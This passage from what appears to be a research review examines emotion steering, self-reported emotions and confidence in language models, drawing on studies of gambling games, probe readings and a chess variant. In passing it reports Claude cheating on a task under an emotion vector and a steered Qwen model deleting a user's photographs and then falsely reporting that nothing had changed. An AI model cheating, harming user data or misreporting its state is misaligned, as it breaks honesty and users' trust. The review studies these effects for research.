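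Movement in the human direction, which is the part specific to emotion, averaged about 3% of the range. Nearly half of the combinations of game and emotion had no expected direction and counted as zero, so the average understates the effect in the remaining combinations. The largest effects were in the ultimatum game, in which a player can reject an unfair offer at their own expense. One model, Zamba2-2.7B, scored above 0.33 in that game. However, research on people predicts more rejection under anger, disgust, fear and sadness, so a model that rejected more offers under almost any emotion direction would score well without distinguishing between emotions.

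In the escalation game, where players can keep bidding to avoid admitting a loss, several models' choices shifted slightly in the opposite direction from people's. The Gemma models' choices shifted about as much as the average model's, but the shifts bore almost no resemblance to people's in any game.

### Anger in a card game

Researchers can also induce an emotion with a prompt instead of steering. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine an emotional scene and describe it without naming the emotion. They left the description in the conversation and had the models play the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists have long used to study emotion and decisions.

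A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card, but their penalties are so heavy that the player loses money in the long run. The other two pay only $50 per card but leave the player with a net gain. The usual score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, and it should rise as the player learns.

Ho and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. They ran each one as three kinds of agent: one that saw a list of past results, one that also reasoned before every draw, and one that wrote itself notes on strategy. Inducing emotions did not significantly change the score on average, whereas an earlier study of people found that mood affected how quickly they learned.

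That null result is weak evidence against an effect, because the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers played 18 games under each condition, and a comparison of samples that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

Anger did have large effects in some combinations of model and agent, mostly early in the game. Cohen's *d* gives the difference between angry and neutral games in standard deviations. With the simplest agent, anger reduced the number of different decks that a model tried in its first ten draws, with *d* = −0.85 for Qwen3-4B and −0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B tended to try more decks when angry, with *d* = 0.33 and 0.56.

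Anger also made Qwen2.5-7B commit to a deck about 11 rounds sooner, counting commitment as the first time it drew from one deck three times in a row (*d* = −1.29, p = 0.0003). GPT-oss-20b committed later (*d* = 0.85). With so many combinations and measures, a few differences would reach the usual threshold by chance, but a p-value of 0.0003 is too small to explain that way. None of these changes led to a significantly better or worse score in rounds 21 to 40.

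When GPT-oss-20b kept notes on strategy and had a bad first 20 rounds, it also recovered less in the next 20 if it was angry. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to turn early results into firm rules. Llama kept adjusting to its latest results and showed no such pattern.

### Acting afraid and being pushed towards fear

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of prompting and steering on the same decisions. The prompts gave the model an emotional persona or scene and told it to simulate the feeling. Most of the results come from Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before each answer.

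In one task, the model chose between a sure amount *S* and a chance *p* of winning *G*. The gamble's advantage in expected value is

Δ = *pG* − *S*.

Δ is the gamble's expected value minus the sure amount, so it is $5 when the choice is between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The researchers fitted the probability of gambling as σ(*τ*Δ + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A large *τ* means the model responds sharply to differences in expected value, and *b* shifts it towards or away from gambling whatever the value of Δ. Without any induced emotion, Qwen3-4B switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble near Δ = 0.

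When the prompt told the model to be afraid, even mildly, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more often, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. Steering the model towards fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more as the gamble improved. This is closer to the human pattern, although steering had smaller and less reliable effects.

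The model's reasoning suggests why. After a fear prompt, the model reasoned in a neutral tone and used fear as a premise, roughly that a frightened person would avoid gambles and so it should too. After steering, its reasoning took on an emotional tone. Tak and colleagues call the first pattern "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking".

Steering and prompting sometimes had opposite effects. People usually prefer a bet with known 50:50 odds to one with unknown odds, but this preference has been weaker in people who feel sad. Steering Qwen3-4B towards sadness also weakened the preference, but a sad prompt strengthened it. In some tasks neither method had much effect. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much the model relied on stereotypes when judging a case.

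The researchers compared a "medium" emotion in the prompt with a steering strength of 35. There is no basis for treating these as equivalent, so the comparison doesn't establish that prompts are stronger in general.

These differences help explain why the card game showed so little effect. Tak and colleagues told the model which emotion to simulate, then asked a question with an obvious answer for a frightened person. It is much less obvious which deck an angry person should choose, and Ho and colleagues never named the emotion, so a model that was only playing a part had less to guide its choice. The emotional scene also appeared only once, before a game of 100 rounds. If emotion vectors in small models are as short-lived as Claude's, the scene may have had little effect by round 40, while the results of earlier draws kept moving every player towards the better decks. Steering, by contrast,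 can apply the same influence throughout the game.

Dubedy's personas are more like the fear prompts, since they include instructions about risk. GPT-4.1 could have worked out how such a person would bet and feel without any internal state of caution affecting the bet.

### What steering can show about a label

To check their steering, Lin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models to choose their current emotion from seven labels while steering one layer at a time. They then counted the layers at which the steered emotion's label was the most probable.

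At a steering strength of 1, which is within the range used in the games, the matching label ranked first at 20 of 88 layers for anger, 3 for happiness, and none for sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. At a strength of 80, it ranked first at only 29 layers for anger and 4 for fear. Yet the Qwen2.5 models were among those whose choices shifted most clearly in the same way as people's. Lin and colleagues steered many layers at once in the games, which might have made the labels more accurate, and some of the directions may represent their emotions poorly. Still, a direction can evidently change a model's choices at strengths where it seldom makes the model name the matching emotion.

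Directions can also change a model's self-reports without changing its behaviour, as did those that Kocielnik and colleagues built from descriptions of risk-taking people. Their combined directions, designed to make report and behaviour diverge, did so in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Claude's emotion vectors also came from descriptions of characters, but they did change its behaviour. The results may differ because of model size, because emotions differ from personality traits, or because of the tasks. Claude wrote at length before it cheated, so the vector had many chances to affect the outcome, while the small models only gave a short answer in a game.

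An emotion direction can influence a choice even if the reported label is inaccurate. If adding a direction for caution made an open model stop more often in the slot-machine game, researchers would still need to show that the direction is active in ordinary rounds, when nobody adds it, and that it causes the model to write CAUTIOUS.

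## Do emotion ratings describe the state the model was in before it was asked?

Asking a model to label its emotion can change the state the label is supposed to describe. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether open models can rate their own emotional states during a conversation, and at first concluded that they can. *Don't Ask*, a much larger version of the study from October 2026, found that the ratings mostly followed the state the model was in after the question.

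### Rating a conversation turn by turn

In the larger version, eight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as balcony herb gardens. The other 40 were meant to bring out a particular state, such as sadness over another rejected application.

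The researchers then went back to every turn, cut the conversation off after the model's response, and asked it a question, such as how happy it was right now from 0 to 9. They used separate copies of the conversation to ask about interest, focus and impulsivity. The questions and ratings were never added to the original conversation, so they couldn't affect later turns.

Models tend to give the same few digits over and over, so the researchers used the average digit, weighted by the probability *p*(*i*) that the model gave to each digit *i*:

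*r* = Σ *i* *p*(*i*).

A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 therefore has a rating of 5.3.

They also built a probe for each of the four states. For wellbeing, a model answered neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under an instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad. The probe is based on the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers. The researchers read it at three points:

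- Before: averaged over the model's response just before the rating question.
- After: at the token where the model begins its answer to the rating question.
- Control: at the token where the model begins its next ordinary response, in the conversation without the rating question.

The control reading is needed because any new message from the user changes the activations. Comparing it with the "after" reading shows what further change the rating question causes.

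The before reading had a significant positive link with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those it explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. The after reading had such a link in 19 combinations and explained an average of 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they include only the significant combinations. Across all 32, the before reading explained 1.0%, the after reading 8.4% and the control reading 0.5%. So the ratings carry very little information about the earlier state, and even after the question the matching probe doesn't explain most of their variation.

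The ratings were also misleading about trends. Between the first turn and the tenth, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings of interest and focus rose too, while their probes fell.

### What the question changes

To measure the effect of the question, Martorell and Bianchi subtracted the average control reading from the average after reading and divided by the standard deviation of the control readings:

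Δ = (mean after − mean control) / SD(control).

The median size of this shift was 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the model's last response produced a similar shift, as the table shows. The links are how many standard deviations the rating changes for each standard deviation of change in the probe. All figures are averages over the eight models.

| | Link with rating, before | Link with rating, after | Shift from asking about the state | Shift from asking about length |
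|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +2.96 | +2.74 |

The rating question also changed which conversations had high readings and which had low ones. If it had shifted every reading by the same amount, the ratings could still have ranked the conversations correctly. For wellbeing, the probe reading at the start of one ordinary response correlated 0.58 with the reading at the start of the next. When the researchers inserted the rating question instead, the reading after it correlated only 0.17 with the reading at the start of that next response. For focus, the correlation fell from 0.57 to zero.

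Since the length question has nothing to do with feelings, the shift probably comes from something all the questions share, such as the instruction to output only a number. The "bored" side of the interest probe was built using an instruction to keep responses minimal, so the probe may partly be detecting that the model is about to give a one-digit answer. A question that invites a longer answer could have a different effect.

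The wellbeing rating had a link of 0.33 with the probe reading after the wellbeing question, but only 0.07 with the same probe's reading after the length question, so the rating doesn't follow just any disturbed state. This difference may be less impressive than it looks, because the reading after the wellbeing question is taken when the model is about to write its digit. The probe could be detecting that digit rather than a feeling the digit describes.

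### How a rating can depend on a state and misdescribe an earlier one

Asking a model to rate its emotions can change the state it is in, so the rating can depend on that state and still be wrong about what it was before the question. Similarly, a cold thermometer dipped into a thimble of hot tea cools the tea and then shows the cooled temperature.

Let *s* be the state before the question and *a* the state after it. Suppose that

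*a* = *c* + *ks* + *u* and *r* = *ba* + *ε*,

where *c* is the shift that the question always causes, *k* is how much of the earlier state carries over, *u* is whatever else the question brings about in that conversation, and *ε* is noise in the rating. If *b* is large, the rating depends strongly on the state after the question. If *k* is close to zero, the rating still reveals almost nothing about *s*.

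Steering can separate *b* from *k*. When Martorell and Bianchi added the matching direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, the ratings moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations and the opposite way in two. But this steering changes the state both before and after the question, so in LLaMA 3B they also steered each part separately. The table shows how many points the rating changed between steering one way and the other.

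| | Steering throughout | Only before the question | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

In the equations, steering before the question by an amount *δ* changes the rating by *bkδ*, and steering from the question onwards changes it by *bδ*. Dividing the third column by the fourth therefore gives a rough estimate of *k*, which is about 0.44 for focus and no more than 0.03 for the other three. Even for focus, steering only the last response before the question changed the rating by just 0.05 points. Weak steering doesn't explain this small change, because the steering moved the probe during that response by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation.

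The choice of direction also matters less reliably than the 25 out of 32 result suggests. For each state in LLaMA 3B and LLaMA 1B, the researchers steered along 20 random directions of the same size. The matching direction moved the rating more than any of the random ones in only four of the eight cases. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also warns of "causal bypassing", in which an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without going through the state. For example, adding a "happy" direction just as the model picks a digit might simply make high numbers more likely.

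### Which state does a rating follow?

A happiness rating should follow the happiness probe more closely than it follows the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. Even with the after readings, the matching probe had the strongest link in only 9 of the 32 combinations, where chance would give 8. In LLaMA 3B, the focus rating had a link of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. However, a more sensitive test that compares the sizes of the links found slightly stronger links with the matching probe (p = 0.013).

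Ratings of wellbeing and focus also correlated more strongly with each other (0.42) than the two probes did (−0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it). Perhaps the models tend to give higher numbers in some conversations, whatever the question is about.

The models may also be judging the conversation as a reader would. Martorell and Bianchi asked them how happy, interested, focused or impulsive "the assistant" and "the user" seemed. The association between self-ratings and ratings of the assistant ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, and the association with ratings of the user ranged from 0.27 to 0.38. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to that of the assistant. This is hard to explain if self-ratings come only from the model's own state.

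### How much weight the result can bear

These results depend on whether the probes measure the right thing. The researchers checked this by steering responses in opposite directions and asking another model which response sounded happier, more interested and so on. It chose correctly in 63% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and the state. In all 32 combinations, the probes also separated responses written under opposite instructions (for example, to be as happy as possible), although one difference wasn't significant.

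These checks mostly concern how the text sounds. The instruction for the "sad" side of the wellbeing probe was to show sadness mostly through phrasing and cadence. A rating that doesn't depend on the tone of the last response could still describe some other internal state that the probe doesn't detect. Anthropic's tests of Claude's emotion vectors went further because they also measured what the model did.

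The study's two versions also reported very different results, which is another reason for caution. The first version found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between LLaMA 3B's ratings and probe readings taken before the model was asked. In the later version, the links for the same model are between 0.01 and 0.06, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. The later version used 100 conversations instead of 40, built the probes differently and adjusted for trends over the ten turns. The adjustment can't fully explain the difference, because without it only 7 of the 32 links were significantly positive and 11 were significantly negative.

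The difference between the before and after readings might also come from comparing an average over a whole response with a reading at a single token. To check, the researchers read the probe at the token where the response preceding the question began. That reading's links with the ratings were 0.14 for wellbeing and at most 0.04 for the other states, much closer to those of the before readings than to those of the after readings.

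The link between a model's ratings and its state before it was asked didn't change significantly with model size, on average, in either the LLaMA or the Gemma family. But the largest model had 27 billion parameters, and the conversations included no decision task, so the study can't show how well a much larger model would describe the state behind a choice.

### Evidence that models have some access

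*Latent Introspection* (2026) explains that a model can use its earlier activations, which it keeps in a cache. This does not mean that it uses them when it describes itself.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this in Anthropic's Claude models by adding known concepts to their activations. Lindsey made a direction for a word such as "dust" by subtraction, much as with the emotion vectors. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the direction, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

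Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The standard versions of the models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Adding the same directions during unrelated questions didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its success. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* reports that such a bias confounds this kind of test in small models.

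Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can describe an earlier state. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident, but when he also added the "bread" direction to the activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on a state from before the question. Claude was still wrong about who had written the word, so access to an earlier state doesn't guarantee an accurate account of what happened.

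*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same and varied where it injected a change. Some components influenced whether the model reported an intervention, and others influenced which position it named. This supports a link between internal changes and reports, at least when the task tells the model what to look for. But when Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 trials with an injected concept suggested that the model had noticed it.

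An emotional state can also affect a choice without appearing in the report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a direction for pain to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. They could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. In a text-only comparison, Ferrara showed the model its altered answer without the added direction, to test how much it could infer from its own words.

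Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never named an injected emotion that they couldn't infer from the text. Even when the pain direction stayed active during the question and answer, at about the dose used in earlier work, pain was named in at most 1.9% of trials. The direction still strongly affected Qwen2.5-32B's choices. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction and 16% to 29% under sadness.

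"Pain" may not be the best name for this direction, because in a separate test it made the models write words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but no words for physical pain. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-32B always reported that nothing had changed, which was wrong whatever the state is called. A probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the models answered, so the information was available then. After Ferrara trained the two smaller models to report the injected state, they did so correctly on every new task, but the skill transferred poorly to states not included in the training.

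Models seem to report the stable weights behind their choices more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between GPT-4o's reported and actual weights, which rose to 0.74 after they trained it on examples of accurate reports. That training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for choices based on preferences the model already had, such as which cereal a fictional character would buy. A model may be able to guess some of those weights from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues also allow that learning the new preferences may have taught GPT-4o to describe them correctly without introspecting. These results don't conflict with *Don't Ask*, because a question is less likely to disturb a preference stored in the model's parameters than a passing state in its activations.

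Tests of whether models have an advantage in describing themselves also give mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to explain its own computations generally worked better than training a different model to explain them, even a more capable one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour, but also cites a grammar experiment in which models' judgements matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

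### Asking for an emotion after a decision

If a developer sends a new message asking how a model feels after it has chosen STOP, the situation most closely resembles the one in *Don't Ask*. CAUTIOUS could fairly describe the model's state after the message but be little evidence of the state that led to STOP. Asking about the past doesn't solve this problem. When Martorell and Bianchi asked how the models had felt while writing their last response, the link with the reading taken before the question rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for three of the states and didn't rise significantly for wellbeing, and it never exceeded 0.11.

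In the slot-machine replies, by contrast, GPT-4.1 had to give its decision and emotion together. No new message arrived between STOP and CAUTIOUS, so the label might match the state at the decision more closely. But the request for an emotion could have changed that state beforehand, and the model may have inferred the label from its decision and persona.

Confidence scores may be less vulnerable to this problem, because Martorell and Bianchi cite work that traces these scores to a representation the model forms while it is still answering.

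## How does confidence in a decision differ from certainty about the environment?

A score such as "confidence 65" next to STOP could refer to either how likely it is that stopping was the right choice or how well the model knows the machine's win rate. Neuroscientists who study decisions treat these as separate quantities, and a player can be high on either one and low on the other.

Let *θ* be the machine's win rate and *D* the spins seen so far. A rational player's beliefs about the machine form a probability distribution, *p*(*θ* | *D*), which gives the plausibility of each possible win rate. Environmental confidence is how narrow that distribution is. One common measure is 1/Var(*θ* | *D*). Environmental confidence doesn't depend on what the player decides to do.

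Decisional confidence is the probability that the chosen action is the right one:

P(the chosen action is right | *D*).

It exists only once the player has settled on an action, even if they haven't announced it yet.

To calculate it, one has to say what "right" means. Dubedy's machines pay double, so a $1 bet has an expected profit of 2*θ* − 1 dollars, which is positive only if the machine wins more than half the time. Judged by the expected profit of a single bet, STOP is right if *θ* is below 0.5. Decisional confidence in STOP is then the share of the distribution that lies below 0.5. (This ignores what a player might learn from another spin, which can make a poor bet worth placing early on.)

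### Ten spins or a hundred

Suppose the player starts out thinking that every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *k* wins in *n* spins, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to *θ*^*k* (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *k*), the chance that a machine with that rate would produce those wins and losses. The resulting curve is a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. Its mean and standard deviation are

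*m* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and SD = √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 3)).

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses the same formulas to estimate how often language models win a social game of deception. The table applies these formulas to four slot-machine histories.

| Wins and spins | Best estimate of win rate | SD | 95% interval | Chance that STOP is right | Chance that the next spin loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
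| None yet | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 in 10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 41 in 100 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.32 to 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 50 in 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After 2 wins in 10, the player barely knows the win rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 52%. But almost all of that range is below one half, so STOP is right with a probability of about 0.97. After 50 wins in 100, the player knows the win rate quite precisely, but playing and stopping are equally likely to be right.

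The last column shows a third quantity that people could easily call confidence. After 2 wins in 10 spins, a player who stops has a 97% chance of having made the right choice, but the next spin has only a 75% chance of losing. A model that reports "confidence 75" at that point might be underconfident about its decision or exactly right about the next spin.

Decisional confidence also leaves out how precisely the evidence determines the win rate, which a player needs to know to revise a decision sensibly. The second and third histories support STOP almost equally. If five wins in a row follow, the chance that STOP is right drops to 0.60 for the player who had seen 10 spins, but only to 0.90 for the player who had seen 100.

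People can report something close to environmental confidence. In *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* (Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene, 2015), 18 people watched or listened to long sequences of two stimuli. The probability of each stimulus depended on the one before it, and these probabilities changed without warning. Every 12 to 18 stimuli, participants estimated the probability of the next one and then rated their confidence in the estimate. Their confidence ratings rose and fell with the precision of the distribution an ideal observer would have inferred from the same sequence (p = 0.001).

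Meyniel and colleagues use "environmental uncertainty" for randomness in the world itself, including sudden changes in the probabilities. That differs from uncertainty about what the probabilities are. If a machine is known to win exactly half the time, its probabilities are certain, but each result is as unpredictable as it can be with two outcomes. A model asked for an "uncertainty" score could reasonably output a score for either kind.

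### GPT-4.1's confidence and uncertainty scores

In Dubedy's experiment, GPT-4.1's confidence and uncertainty scores were both higher when it stopped than when it played. Confidence averaged 65.4 when it stopped and 56.6 when it played, while uncertainty was 66.6 and 49.6. One score should have fallen as the other rose if the two were opposites.

Dubedy explains this by reading "confidence" as "decisional certainty rather than environmental certainty". On this reading, the model was unsure about the machine but sure that it should stop. That combination makes sense after 2 wins in 10, but the averages are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 was in that position, because they pool the three personas.

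The Rich and Middle personas each accounted for about half of the roughly 304 stops, and Poor for only about five, according to the earlier reconstruction from the bet counts. But Poor accounted for about 84% of the rounds in which the model played. Comparing STOP with PLAY therefore mostly means comparing Rich and Middle with Poor.

That difference in which personas answered could produce the whole confidence gap. Suppose the Rich persona averaged about 74 and the other two about 57, whether they were playing or stopping. The pooled averages would then match the reported 65.4 for STOP and 56.6 for PLAY, even though no persona was more confident when it stopped. These persona averages are hypothetical, but Dubedy describes the Rich persona as having "distinctively high confidence".

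Still, Dubedy may be right about what the word meant in the model's output. At least 134 of the 150 Rich sessions ended before a single spin, so high confidence in those sessions can't have come from knowing the machine. It could have been confidence in the decision, since stopping is consistent with an instruction to avoid unnecessary risk at almost any win rate. It could also have been self-assurance that GPT-4.1 expressed as part of playing a wealthy character.

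The uncertainty scores are harder to interpret. For the mix of personas alone to explain the gap between stops and plays, the Rich persona would need to average about 84 and the others about 50. High uncertainty would be reasonable for a player who has seen no spins, but a chart caption in the paper describes the Rich persona's uncertainty as low. If it averaged 50 or less when stopping, the Middle persona's stops must have averaged at least 82, which would suggest a real difference between stopping and playing within that persona. But the paper's rank-based effect size implies that a random STOP had a higher uncertainty score than a random PLAY about 83% of the time. That would be difficult if half of the stops came from a persona with low uncertainty, so the caption and the statistics are hard to reconcile.

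In the existing data, only the Middle persona has enough stops (149) and rounds of play (1,026) for a fair comparison. Rich has too few plays, and Poor has too few stops. The comparison would need to match STOP and PLAY scores by machine and round number, because a stop always ends the session and scores may drift as the game goes on.

A sharper test would be to calculate the spread of the Beta distribution and the probability that the chosen action was right, using the wins and losses before each decision. If the score reflects confidence in the decision, it should be about equally high for a stop after 2 wins in 10 and a stop after 41 wins in 100, and much lower for a stop after 50 wins in 100. If it reflects certainty about the environment, it should be high after both of the longer histories. The test would have to exclude the Streak machine because its win rate changes during play.

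### Certain about the board, without a score for the move

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) collected a model's decisions and its beliefs about the environment as it played a variant of chess against a simple program. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. This is the king at first, but from their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer royal status to any of their other pieces, and can transfer it again later. In each reply, the model chose a move and separately gave probabilities for which of the opponent's pieces was royal. Joshi could check these probabilities afterwards because the game software logged every transfer.

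The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, but only one of them was. If its probabilities had been accurate, at least 31 would have been royal on average. Joshi ran the games in two batches, and the model was right in 0 of 22 of these captures in the first batch and 1 of 40 in the second.

Joshi scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the piece was royal and 0 if it wasn't, and lower scores are better. Across all captures in the first batch, the model scored 0.1445, while giving every remaining piece the same probability scored 0.0203.

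Comparing the model with a uniform guess at captures is slightly unfair to the model, because pieces that the opponent leaves open to capture are less likely to be royal. But the model also did worse than a uniform guess when Joshi scored its beliefs on every turn after the first few. Nothing Joshi tested, including a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess once royal status could move. The model should therefore have spread its probabilities more widely, though it couldn't reasonably have been expected to find the royal piece.

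Joshi reports that the high-confidence captures accounted for more than 98% of the difference from the uniform guess in each batch. This suggests a specific failure at the moment of acting rather than general overconfidence, but the Brier score weakens this evidence because it squares errors. A probability of 0.7 given to a false outcome adds 0.49 to the total, while 0.1 adds 0.01, so a few very confident errors would dominate the result in almost any overconfident model. A separate benchmark that Joshi cites had also ranked this model the worst calibrated of fifteen.

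Four other configurations did better, ranging from 2 correct out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few captures, most of the differences among these four could be due to chance.

The model's probabilities were about the location of the royal piece, and it gave no estimate of how likely its move was to be good. The two can differ, because capturing an ordinary piece can be an excellent move. The 1 in 62 result is therefore a failure of environmental confidence. Joshi presents it as a warning to developers who let a system act alone whenever its stated confidence is high, but the study does not show how well the model would have judged its own decisions.

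The model's beliefs also seem to have had little effect on which pieces it captured. In 74% of the 91 captures where it had named at least two candidate squares, it took a piece on a square it hadn't named. The captured square was among its candidates about as often as expected by chance. In one game, the model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20% and a third square zero, then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, so the model won, and someone who saw only the result would have thought it knew where the royal piece was.

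*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but didn't use it to avoid high-stakes errors.

### Do a model's answer scores behave like the chance of being right?

Decisional confidence may be present in a model even if nobody asks for a score. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked for it in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If the possible answers are A and B, the difference is

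LD = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B).

The sign of LD shows which answer the model favours, and its size, |LD|, shows how strongly. A large difference could mean that the answer is very likely to be right, or it could be only a preference that happens to correlate with being right.

To tell these apart, Kumaran and colleagues used a standard model of simple decisions. Someone looks at two patches and says which has the higher contrast. The true difference is Δ, but the observer has only a noisy impression of it,

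*d* = Δ + *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise. The sign of *d* determines the answer. An observer who knows how noisy such impressions are can work out the probability of being right from the size of *d*. Neuroscientists call this probability statistical decision confidence.

The first two predictions are undemanding. As the evidence for an answer gets stronger, the model should choose that answer more often, and LD should move in its favour. The other two are more demanding:

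- Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger |LD| should be right more often.
- As images get easier, |LD| should rise for correct answers and fall for wrong ones.

The last prediction follows from how noise causes errors. When the true difference is large, an observer goes wrong only if noise pushes *d* past zero, and *d* will then usually end up only just past it. Errors on easy images should therefore come with low confidence. A signal could predict correctness quite well without showing this pattern.

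A model gives the same logits every time it sees the same image, so it has no noise of this kind. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images with the same Δ and varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the exact position of a shape. They tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on contrast, size and shape, and its results matched all four predictions in all three tasks. In the contrast task, |LD| rose for correct answers (slope 8.08) and fell for wrong ones (slope −1.11). Two Gemma models and the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's |LD| stayed flat for errors in the contrast task.

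The pattern also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities had the larger population. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, and the true population ratio predicted its answers poorly. But among pairs with similar ratios, Qwen was right more often when |LD| was larger.

So in simple choices, the logits contain the information needed to work out decisional confidence, but they may not themselves be the probability that the choice is right. They might measure only how strongly the evidence favors one option, not how reliable that evidence is. On the slot machine, 2 wins in 10 plays and 20 wins in 100 both give an observed win rate of 20%, so a signal based only on that rate would be the same in both cases. But the probability that STOP is right rises from 0.97 after 10 plays to almost exactly 1 after 100. To get decisional confidence right, a player has to account for how well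 they know the machine.

Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks can't separate these possibilities, because they didn't vary the strength and reliability of the evidence independently. An experimenter could easily do so with a slot machine, by showing the model the same win rate over different numbers of spins.

The results were less clear for blurred pictures of three-dimensional scenes, where Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash had to compare counts of objects or detect whether an object was present. |LD| still predicted correctness at a given level of blur, but it didn't decrease on wrong answers as the pictures got sharper. The prediction that it would decrease may not apply to this task, because blur removes information without favouring either answer and nobody knows what evidence the models used.

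The researchers also tested whether Qwen acted on this signal. They showed Qwen its earlier answers to the contrast task and told it to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of them. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were right, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. |LD| was a better predictor than image difficulty of which answers Qwen would withhold (AUROC 0.840 compared with 0.796).

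Kumaran and colleagues call this policy near-optimal, which is true of how Qwen ranked its answers, since almost all the answers it kept had a large |LD|. But the answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% in the instruction. The researchers had chosen the 60% wording because more permissive versions led Qwen to keep nearly everything and stricter ones led it to withhold nearly everything. Qwen could evidently tell which answers were safer, but it didn't use 60% as a cutoff for their probability of being right.

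A model's written confidence score may measure its readiness to commit to an answer, which differs from both confidence in a decision and certainty about the environment. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was closer to this readiness than to correctness.

### Asking for each quantity separately

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, shows how much the wording can matter in practice. A shopping agent might report low confidence because it has many similar shirts to choose from, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size. A single score can't distinguish these cases, but the agent should ask a question in the second and not necessarily in the first.

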